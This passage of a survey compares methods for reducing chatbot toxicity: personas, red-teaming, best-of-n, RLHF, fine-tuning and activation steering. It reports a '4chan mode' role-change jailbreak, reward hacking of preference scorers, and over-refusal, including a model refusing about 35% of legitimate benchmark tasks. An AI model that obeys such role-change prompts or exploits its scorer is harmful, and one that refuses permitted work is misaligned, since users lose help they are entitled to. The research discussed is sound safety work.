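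People also preferred the pruned NSFW-3B. In paired comparisons, they judged the unpruned version more toxic 78% of the time and the pruned version more engaging 79% of the time. ToxPrune also did better than two filters that asked NSFW-3B to rephrase or regenerate toxic replies, because the model swears constantly and its new attempts usually contained swearing as well.

The test offers little evidence about insults in ordinary words or agreement with a toxic user. The users' messages were harmless, and Llama 3.1 already scored zero, so it could not show any improvement in safety. When Xu and colleagues blocked a list of words in BlenderBot's replies to Reddit threads, some of which were offensive, most of the flagged replies remained.

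### Personas in ChatGPT's instructions

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested 90 personas on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. They used the system prompt, the part of the input where an operator puts general instructions, to tell the model to speak exactly like each persona and copy its style and choice of words.

In one test, the user asked the model to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. Deshpande and colleagues generated five replies to each request and recorded the highest Perspective score. They also measured how often the model answered instead of refusing. In the other test, the model continued each of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once.

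| Persona | Toxicity when asked for something bad | Share of requests answered | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 | 42% | 0.11 |
| Dictators, average | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |

The "good person" persona made the answers milder but did not make the model refuse more often, and it had no measurable effect on the continuations. The "normal person" persona nearly tripled the share of requests that the model answered, although its description is not abusive. A persona can therefore weaken refusals without making the tone much worse, while the "bad person" persona weakened refusals and also made the tone much worse.

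The scores are high partly because the user asked for criticism and the operator asked for a nasty speaker. But even when the user made only a neutral request to "say something" about a subject, more than 8% of the personas' replies had a toxicity score above 0.5.

Deshpande and colleagues also asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of the replies. The Richard Nixon persona scored 0.35, compared with 0.13 for Mandela's.

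### Average effects over 162 personas

*Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to 162 personas and four models: BlenderBot, ChatGPT, Alpaca (7 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion parameters). The personas included general descriptions, such as "an Asian person", as well as occupations and named politicians.

The study measured five harms. The offensiveness test used the same kinds of prompts as Sheng and colleagues' test. For toxic continuation, the models received 1,000 highly toxic sentence openings from the web, and a reply passed if its Perspective score was below 0.5. The "regard" test measured whether a reply showed respect for people. The other two tests measured agreement with stereotypes and with the toxic sentence openings, and a reply passed unless its sentiment was positive. The table gives pass rates averaged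 over the four models.

| Test | No persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Toxic continuation | 87.6% | 83.1% |
| Regard | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| Stereotype agreement | 61.1% | 60.8% |
| Toxic agreement | 81.2% | 80.1% |

Only toxic continuation changed by much more than a point, and it got worse. This contradicts the large average gain in Sheng and colleagues' study, but most of that gain came from a pronoun test that Wan and colleagues did not repeat.

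An average over 162 personas still reveals little about any one of them. The list includes Adolf Hitler, whom no operator would choose to make a chatbot safer. Wan and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each model's pass rates varied from persona to persona:

Harmful difference = (1/5) × Σ over the five tests of the variance in pass rate across personas

ChatGPT had the highest value and Vicuna the lowest. A low value means only that the persona makes little difference, so a model that failed every test with every persona would have a value of zero.

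The study also excluded StableLM because it gave evasive answers to 17.6% of prompts even without a persona. Excluding evasive models makes replies easier to compare, but it also leaves out any effect of personas on refusals, an effect that was substantial in Deshpande and colleagues' test.

### Agreeable personalities in newer chat models

A benevolent description had a much larger effect on three models from 2024. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts describing high and low levels of the six traits in HEXACO, a psychological model of personality. They first checked that each prompt shifted the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire in the direction it described. The models then continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the average Perspective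 score, multiplied by 100, for some of the personalities.

| Personality | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1, 70B | Qwen2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| High honesty-humility | 8.3 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 11.9 | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| Low extraversion | 10.1 | 15.5 | 16.9 |

High agreeableness reduced measured toxicity by 52% to 59%. In Llama and Qwen, this reduction was larger than the increase caused by low agreeableness. The "good" and "bad" personas in ChatGPT did not show this pattern.

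Part of that difference may be due to how toxic the models' replies were without a persona. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama on BOLD, a set of milder prompts on subjects such as occupations and religion, where it scored only 3.1 without a personality. High agreeableness lowered this to 2.7, while low agreeableness raised it to 15.3. A good persona can do little for a model whose replies are already mild, and ChatGPT's score of 0.09 on continuations also left little toxicity to reduce.

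Some of the benefit seems to come from giving the model any personality. Across twelve personality prompts and three models, 30 of the 36 combinations had lower toxicity than the same model without a personality. Even low extraversion and low honesty-humility lowered the score on all three models. The instructions may make the model less likely to continue in the style of the original web text. As in the BlenderBot study, separating this from the effect of the trait would require a neutral description.

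Low honesty-humility can also lower a model's score without improving its replies. GPT-4o mini was asked to continue an angry sentence about anyone who criticises the speaker. With low agreeableness, it called such a person an "absolute fool" and scored 61.2, while with low honesty-humility it wrote "absolute genius" and scored 2.4. Wang and colleagues advise against using this personality to reduce toxicity, because a flattering chatbot may lose users' trust and agree with them insincerely.

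A highly agreeable chatbot might also be more likely to go along with a toxic user in conversation. The study did not test this because its prompts were unfinished sentences.

### Harmful personas in 2025 and 2026

Training can make a model harder to push towards harmful behaviour with a persona. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained to show beneficial traits with a baseline model on five health and mental health tests. It places different persona prompts before the conversations, including one that encourages misleading medical advice.

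| Model | Alignment score, standard prompt | Alignment score, harmful medical persona |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 |
| Trained for beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.336 |

The harmful persona lowered the trained model's score by less than half as many points as it lowered the baseline's. Both models responded about equally well to a persona that encouraged careful advice. Training can therefore reduce the effect of a bad persona while preserving that of a good one, at least for medical advice. The tests did not measure insults or prejudice.

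*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit. The researchers asked three models to answer questions as particular people, then rewrote the personas to make them antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. On several measures, the new personas brought the models' overly benevolent answers closer to those of real people, but never made them less benevolent than the human reference. This limit makes human opinion harder to simulate, but it helps operators who want to prevent abuse. The study is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a toxic user, because the task was to imitate people's answers.

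Personas still weaken safety in other ways. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models with harmful and harmless requests over long conversations. At first, models with personas complied with more harmful requests than models without them and refused more harmless ones. The gap on harmful requests narrowed as conversations went on. Models with personas answered unsafe requests more often in every category except discrimination, the category closest to toxic replies.

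Training a model for role-play can also undo some of its safety training. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which such training made models better at playing their characters but less safe with some personas and scenarios. It also cites evidence that conversations written by language models can contain neutrally worded threats, which toxicity scorers may miss.

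### Are personas a good baseline?

The main reason to include a persona as a baseline is that it is easy to apply. A sentence in the prompt requires no training, helper model or access to the model's weights, so researchers can use it with almost any chat model. If "You are patient and forgiving" halves a model's toxicity score, a method that has any of these requirements should do better on the same model to justify the extra effort.

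Few studies directly compare styles and personas with other methods. In Xu and colleagues' human test, the calm token did far worse than a filter, although the token was used on a smaller model. Zhou and colleagues compared role prompts against written principles and fixed examples, but did not isolate the effect of the role. The persona studies on BlenderBot, ChatGPT and the three models from 2024 included no guided-decoding or fine-tuning baseline.

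Perspective-taking prompts, a related idea, ask a model to consider another person's point of view. *DeFrame* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *Walking in Others' Shoes*, on using them to reduce toxicity and bias. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) uses them to detect toxicity, asking a model to judge whether a text would be toxic to a particular kind of person. Such a judge could improve a filter, but its accuracy is not evidence that a chatbot with the same prompt would write safer replies.

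There is also little evidence about the quality of the replies. Wang and colleagues did not test how the personalities they used affected performance on other tasks, and Xu and colleagues did not include the style tokens in their test of engagingness. A useful comparison would therefore measure toxicity and also count how often a system refuses harmless requests or agrees with toxic users.

A persona protects a chatbot only while the instruction stays in the system prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt can replace "a good person" with "a bad person", which raised toxicity from 0.06 to 0.62 in Deshpande and colleagues' test. A separate filter on the finished reply would remain in place after such an edit.

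## Prompting, choosing among samples, and reinforcement learning

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared prompting, sampling and training on the same Anthropic base models. They asked 324 US crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers made 38,961 attempts, most of them one to four turns long. They did not know which of four kinds of assistant they were talking to.

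### Four assistants and one preference model

Each assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

- The plain model had one short example conversation in its prompt, which made it answer like an assistant but added no safety measure.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling assistant used the prompted model to write 16 replies to each message. It showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful.
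- The RLHF assistant, named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, started as the prompted model. Further training then made it more likely to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

Ganguli and colleagues scored replies with preference models, which are language models trained to predict workers' choices. At every turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The training data came from 17,739 conversations with the largest prompted model, plus separate comparisons about helpfulness, because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help. Rejection sampling and RLHF used the same preference models, so they differ mainly in how they use the score.

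Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the formula that most preference models assume. If r is the score of a reply, then:

P(people prefer reply a to reply b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If two replies score 1 and −1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time. Scores of 101 and 99 also give 88%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A preference model can therefore rank the replies to a message, but ordinary comparisons contain no information about the score at which a reply becomes acceptable.

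### What the attacks achieved

Ganguli and colleagues had the worker rate each attack's success from 0 to 4. They also scored every reply with the preference model and used the lowest score to represent the whole conversation.

| Assistant | Workers' ratings | Lowest preference-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | no clear difference from the plain model | little difference from the plain model, but slightly worse at 52 billion parameters |
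| Rejection sampling | hardest to attack | safer than the plain model, with no trend by size |
| RLHF | no clear trend by size | safer as size increased, and level with rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters |

The 14 example conversations made little difference, although Anthropic researchers had earlier found that they reduced toxicity, especially in the largest model. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier research used fixed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which are less provocative than people who adapt their attacks to the replies. Meade and colleagues improved safety with examples, but they chose the examples to match each conversation and also tested on fixed messages.

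Larger RLHF models resisted attacks better according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' ratings did not confirm this. The preference model's scores favour both RLHF and rejection sampling, because both methods use the same kind of model, RLHF to reward replies and rejection sampling to select them. Rejection sampling's lead has better support, because it also did best on the workers' ratings, which do not depend on the preference model.

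The ratings are noisy, however. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings counted only as success or failure.

Rejection sampling seems to work partly by selecting evasive replies. When one of the 16 sampled answers to a hostile message is evasive, it is probably among the least harmful, so the preference model tends to select it. The test did not penalize evasion, because the workers judged only whether they had drawn out something bad. Ganguli and colleagues noticed the evasiveness by reading the replies and did not measure how often each assistant was evasive.

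Both methods still produced some very harmful replies. In one conversation, the rejection-sampling assistant answered a harmful question and became reluctant only when the questions grew more harmful. Anthropic's researchers also found an attack that the crowdworkers had not tried. They asked the RLHF assistant to enter "4chan mode", named after an anonymous message board, and it wrote offensive text, much as ChatGPT did when assigned an abusive persona.

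The overall results cover dangerous advice as well as toxic replies. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common topics in a sample of attacks that reviewers labelled, but some workers asked for help with violence or cheating. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language.

### Paying during training or during use

| Assistant | Extra training | Extra work for each message |
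|---|---|---|
| Prompted | none | 14 example conversations in the input |
| Rejection sampling | preference model | 15 more replies, and 16 scores |
| RLHF | preference model and reinforcement learning | none |

With rejection sampling, writing and scoring 16 replies takes roughly 32 times as much computation as writing one, because the preference model was as large as the assistant. Users never see 15 of those 16 replies. Generating the replies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

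RLHF moves the extra computation to training, so the finished assistant writes one reply at normal speed. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the model changes in each update. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, PPO takes a lot of computation because it needs fresh replies from the changing model throughout training and a separate estimate of the expected score.

Developers can also train a model to reproduce the effects of the other two methods, which avoids the extra computation at each reply. Anthropic used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the example conversations were still in its prompt. For rejection sampling, or best-of-n, a developer can fine-tune the model on the selected replies, as Meta did with Llama 2 (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*).

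### How far each method moves the base model

Like Faal and colleagues' reinforcement learning, RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given message, training tries to maximise:

average score − β × D(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two models' replies are:

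D(π, π₀) = Σ over replies y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If every harmless reply scores 1 and every toxic reply scores −1, the formula multiplies the odds of a toxic reply by exp(−2/β). With β = 1, this factor is 0.135. If 20% of the starting model's replies to a message are toxic, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.034, or 3.3% of replies. If 90% are toxic, the share falls only to 55%. With β = 0.5, the two shares fall to 0.5% and 14%. These figures describe the ideal solution, which PPO only approximates. DPO starts from the same solution but trains directly on pairs of replies, without a separate preference model.

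In best-of-n sampling, n takes the place of β. The distance from the base model is at most:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance (KL divergence) between best-of-n sampling and the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit grows slowly, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is an upper limit, though researchers had often treated it as the exact distance. In their example, a model has two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better reply, but the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The expression is close to the true distance when each possible reply is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the samples.

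Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n can beat a single reply from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the scorer, or 94% for n = 16. A new reply from the base model is as likely as each of the other 16 to score highest among all 17, so it wins one time in 17.

If a share t of the base model's replies to a message is toxic, removing all of them requires a distance of at least −log(1 − t). This is 0.22 nats when 20% are toxic and 2.30 nats when 90% are. Best-of-16 has a distance of only 1.84 nats, so it cannot remove all the toxic replies in the 90% case, even with a perfect scorer. If the training succeeds, RLHF can get as close to removing all toxic replies as its developers like by lowering β.

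### Why errors in the scorer matter more as n grows

With a perfect scorer and independent samples, best-of-16 returns a toxic reply only when all 16 samples are toxic. If 20% of replies to a message are toxic, the probability of this is 0.2¹⁶, or about one in 150 billion. If 90% are toxic, it is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%.

Ganguli and colleagues made the task harder by showing two replies and asking which was more harmful, so both had to be harmless. When 90% of replies are toxic, 16 samples contain fewer than two harmless replies 51% of the time.

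When 20% of sampled replies are toxic, best-of-n with a perfect scorer would almost never return a toxic one, so nearly every toxic reply from a real system must come from a scoring error. Suppose the scorer's only mistake is to rate one toxic reply in 100 above every harmless reply. The next table shows the chance that best-of-n then returns a toxic reply.

| Samples | 20% toxic, perfect scorer | 20% toxic, with errors | 90% toxic, perfect scorer | 90% toxic, with errors |
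|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 3.2% | 18.5% | 29.2% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 12.0% | 0.1% | 44.0% |
| 256 | almost 0 | 40.1% | almost 0 | 90.1% |

With a perfect scorer, more samples always reduce the risk of a toxic reply. When the scorer makes errors, the risk is lowest at four samples for the first message and at about 24 for the second. Beyond that point, each new sample is more likely to add an overrated toxic reply than to supply a harmless reply that was missing. With 256 samples, the first message is twice as likely to get a toxic reply as with no selection.

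A real scorer's errors may be milder, since an overrated reply does not always outrank every good one. But best-of-n picks the reply with the highest score, so it favors the replies that the scorer overrates most, even when the scorer is accurate on average.

### Best-of-n with real scorers in 2025 and 2026

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the score keeps rising. It also occurs outside safety. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems first rises with n and then falls.

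Choosing among more samples can improve average quality while making bad selections more common. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, had a small language model continue film reviews and counted a continuation as acceptable if its sentiment was positive. With one sample for each of 1,000 prompts, their scorer accepted 104 unacceptable continuations. With 32 samples per prompt, it accepted 210, although the average quality of the selected text was higher.

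Rho and Lee's scorer was trained on comparisons in which the judge could also reject both texts, so a score above zero was meant to indicate an acceptable text. They raised the threshold as the number of samples grew. The system checked the best of the first 16 samples and generated 16 more only if that one failed. This reduced the false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. A threshold also lets a system reject every sample, whereas ordinary best-of-n must return one even if all of them are toxic. A chatbot could then send a non-sequitur, as Xu and colleagues' two-stage system did.

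A safety filter before the selection does not solve the problem by itself. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) generated 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The filter Llama Guard 3 removed replies it classified as unsafe, and a preference model chose among the rest. A separate classifier then labelled the chosen reply safe or unsafe. The last two columns divide the unsafe choices at 256 samples by their cause.

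| Preference model | Unsafe, 1 sample | Unsafe, 256 samples | No safe reply passed the filter | An unsafe reply outscored every safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

A larger search made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. The samples and the filter were the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the preference model. Reporting a best-of-n baseline with only one preference model could therefore make the method look much better or worse than it would with another.

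Wachi and colleagues also tested a cautious selection rule, which limits how much high scores influence the choice of reply. Its choices were closer to random selection, which helped with Beaver. With Skywork, it chose unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary best-of-n did. The rule cannot detect unsafe replies that passed the filter. It only limits how heavily the preference model can favour them, which also limits the benefit of a good preference model.

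More comparisons can improve the scorer, but the return diminishes quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much selection or training can improve true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among the base model's replies, K is the distance from the base model in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given message. The gain depends on the smaller of K and the logarithm. Once the logarithm is smaller, moving further from the base model brings no guaranteed benefit and increases the risk of exploiting the scorer's errors. Ten times as many comparisons add only about log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful distance.

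Aouad and colleagues checked this with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model's preferences as ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the base model's replies by score, so RLHF probably faces a similar limit. The experiments measured general quality on varied prompts, and a toxicity scorer may be easier or harder to train.

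Liu, Shi and Sun list signs that RLHF is exploiting the scorer, namely repetitive, wordy or exaggerated replies that score well but that people dislike. One common remedy is to average the scores of several preference models, which helps when they make different mistakes.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is not always better than fine-tuning on good examples. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) compared the two on instruction-tuned versions of RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned the models on DialoCONAN, dialogues in which one speaker argues against the other's hate speech. For reinforcement learning, they used a hate-speech classifier to provide the reward.

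They tested both methods on 5,549 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective.

| Model | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Falcon 7B | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The paper labels these values (0.13, 0.09 and so on) as percentages, but they are probably proportions, since 0.13% of the prompts would be only seven. The two methods did about equally well, and the one-point gap for RedPajama is about as large as its 95% margin of error. In Faal and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning did much better than DAPT, but DAPT trains a model on ordinary non-toxic text, while Scalena and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of how to answer hatred.

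The published examples suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in how readily the model contradicts the user, which the toxicity scores don't capture. In response to a prompt insulting a woman called Joanna, the fine-tuned RedPajama objected to the insult. The version trained by reinforcement learning described her as intelligent and talented, but added that her behaviour was often hurtful. Perspective gave the two replies similar scores, 0.38 and 0.43. A classifier that rewards any reply without hate speech gives the model no reason to contradict the user, whereas nearly every example in DialoCONAN includes a reply that does. A few examples cannot establish a pattern, and Scalena and colleagues did not measure how often the models agreed with users.

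They measured which words of the prompt influenced each reply. Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This is consistent with the fine-tuned model responding to the whole prompt, but it does not show that the more even influence caused the lower toxicity.

### Over-refusal, and safety-trained models as baselines

Ganguli and colleagues noticed evasive replies but did not count them. Developers now usually test for both harmful replies and over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests.

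Recent models from the large companies have often become better at both handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. But the trade-off persists in some areas. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

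Over-refusal varies so much by subject that a single figure can mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the same model refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The model had flagged science questions as related to cybersecurity or biology. A test of toxicity therefore needs harmless requests on similar subjects, such as a question about the history of a slur.

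Smaller open models better represent what researchers start from when they test a new method. Without added rules, the Qwen3 model in Wang, Wang and colleagues' study gave safe replies to just over two-thirds of harmful requests. The older Qwen2.5 in Wachi and colleagues' test still gave some unsafe replies after filtering. Most prompts in both studies are dangerous requests, so neither result is a general rate of toxic replies.

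Results also depend on the model version. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

With a commercial chatbot, it can be unclear which model a test measures. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with separate safety classifiers. When Claude Fable 5 refused a task on Agents' Last Exam, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. The testing company Artificial Analysis included such substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

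The system prompt also changes the baseline. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai app made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. Changing that prompt also corrected most of the problems Anthropic had found in Fable 5's replies about suicide and self-harm. Instructions can evidently improve a model that has had safety training, although Ganguli and colleagues' 14 example conversations barely helped one that had not. Researchers who use the API without a system prompt are therefore testing a weaker baseline than the one app users encounter.

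## Steering internal activations compared with prompting and training

A system prompt changes a model's input, and training changes its weights. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the input as it writes a reply. Steering requires access to these activations, which researchers have with open models but customers of a commercial chatbot usually lack. It needs little data, sometimes fewer than a hundred example sentences.

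### A direction from toxic to non-toxic text

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and after every layer a list of numbers, often several thousand long, represents that token. To find a steering direction, researchers run the model on toxic and non-toxic texts and average the activations for each set. They then subtract the toxic average from the non-toxic one. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe this "difference-in-means" as the basis of several popular methods. During generation, the simplest of them add a multiple of the difference to each activation:

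h' = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and λ is the strength.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Toxic texts average (4, 1) and non-toxic texts average (1, 3), so v is the difference, (−3, 2). If the activation is (3.5, 1) when the model is about to write an insult, steering with λ = 1 moves it to (0.5, 3), close to the non-toxic average. Steering with λ = 3 moves it to (−5.5, 7), far from both averages, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense. Steering can also damage harmless text, because even λ = 1 moves an activation already at the non-toxic average from (1, 3) to (−2, 5).

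A single direction can also be too crude because one concept may occupy several separate regions, as Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*. Suppose half the toxic texts are threats at (4, 1) and half are slurs at (2, 7). Their average is (3, 4), so v is (−2, −1). Steering then moves threats to (2, 0) and slurs to (0, 6), and neither ends up near (1, 3). Abdullaev and colleagues instead group the texts into clusters, compute a shift for each cluster, and blend the shifts according to which clusters are nearest to the current activation.

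### Steering only when toxicity is likely

Conditional steering tries to leave harmless text alone. In a study first posted in December 2025 and later revised, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing steering methods. Their method, DSAS, computes a value g between 0 and 1 for every token at each steered layer. For a method that adds a direction, the formula becomes:

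h' = h + g(h) × λv

In the two-number example, suppose g is 0.9 for the insult and 0.05 for the harmless activation. With the original v and λ = 1, the insult's activation moves from (3.5, 1) to (0.8, 2.8), while the harmless one moves only from (1, 3) to (0.85, 3.1).

The gate is a logistic regression, a classifier that outputs a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, using each sentence's average activation because they had no labels showing which tokens made a sentence toxic. They then tested it on online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within a toxic comment, it gave a random toxic token a higher value than a random harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, so it locates toxic words better than chance, but not precisely.

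They illustrated the effect by steering a model away from bananas. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model wrote about computer code with ordinary steering but continued the story with the gate.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, also avoid unnecessary changes. They measure how far an activation already lies along the non-toxic direction and base the correction on its distance from a target, so an activation at the target is left unchanged. They choose the size of the correction partly by approximating how the later layers will transform it.

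### DSAS on three models

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the gate on two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They added it to three steering methods:

- CAA adds the difference between the two averages.
- ITI trains a classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic activations and pushes activations across its boundary.
- LinEAS learns how to rescale and shift the activations, training all the steered layers together.

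The comparison also included three other conditional steering methods. CAST turns steering on or off depending on the input, MERA varies the steering strength with the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation designed to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged.

The steering examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, but the test prompts came from TET, a collection designed to provoke toxic text. A classifier scored the output for toxicity. The researchers measured side effects using perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3% of its original value.

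| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 1.5B | Perplexity, Qwen 1.5B | MMLU, Qwen 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 13.95 | 59.8% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 14.10 | 60.0% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 14.27 | 60.0% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 14.16 | 59.8% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
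| LinEAS | 9.8% | 13.95 | 59.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 14.32 | 59.5% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 13.97 | 59.3% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.28 | 59.1% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 14.19 | 60.0% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine pairings of method and model. Its advantage over other conditional methods is less consistent. On the larger Qwen model, CAST did better than two of the three DSAS versions, with no loss on MMLU. Combined with the gate, LinEAS gave the lowest toxicity on the two smaller models and CAA gave the lowest on the largest.

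The gate slows generation only slightly. Processing one conversation at a time, the smaller Qwen model generated 26.9 tokens per second with neither CAA nor the gate, 26.2 with CAA alone and 24.9 with both.

The side-effect tests use Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions, which contain little toxic language, so they mainly check that the gate stays nearly closed on clean text. They don't measure what happens when the gate opens on a legitimate message, such as one in which a user describes being bullied or asks what a slur means.

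### Why one strength is not enough

Every steering method has a strength setting, so its toxicity score depends partly on how much damage to the model the researchers accept. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore varied the strength, λ, from 0 to 10 and plotted toxicity against perplexity and MMLU accuracy. As λ rose, toxicity fell but perplexity and MMLU accuracy worsened, sharply at high strengths. The best combinations form a Pareto front, on which a user can reduce toxicity further only by accepting more damage. At any given level of toxicity, the gated methods had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than the same methods without the gate.

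Results at a single steering strength can be very misleading. The next table shows CAA on the smaller Qwen model with λ = 1, applied at different points in each layer. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model adds each block's output to a running total.

| Where CAA acts | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
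|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (untreated) | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% |
| Output of the attention block | 12.1% | 14.26 | 59.5% |
| Running total after attention | 27.1% | 15.37 | 57.2% |
| Output of the feed-forward block | 0% | above 100 | below 25% |
| Running total after feed-forward | 6.6% | 17.24 | 55.6% |

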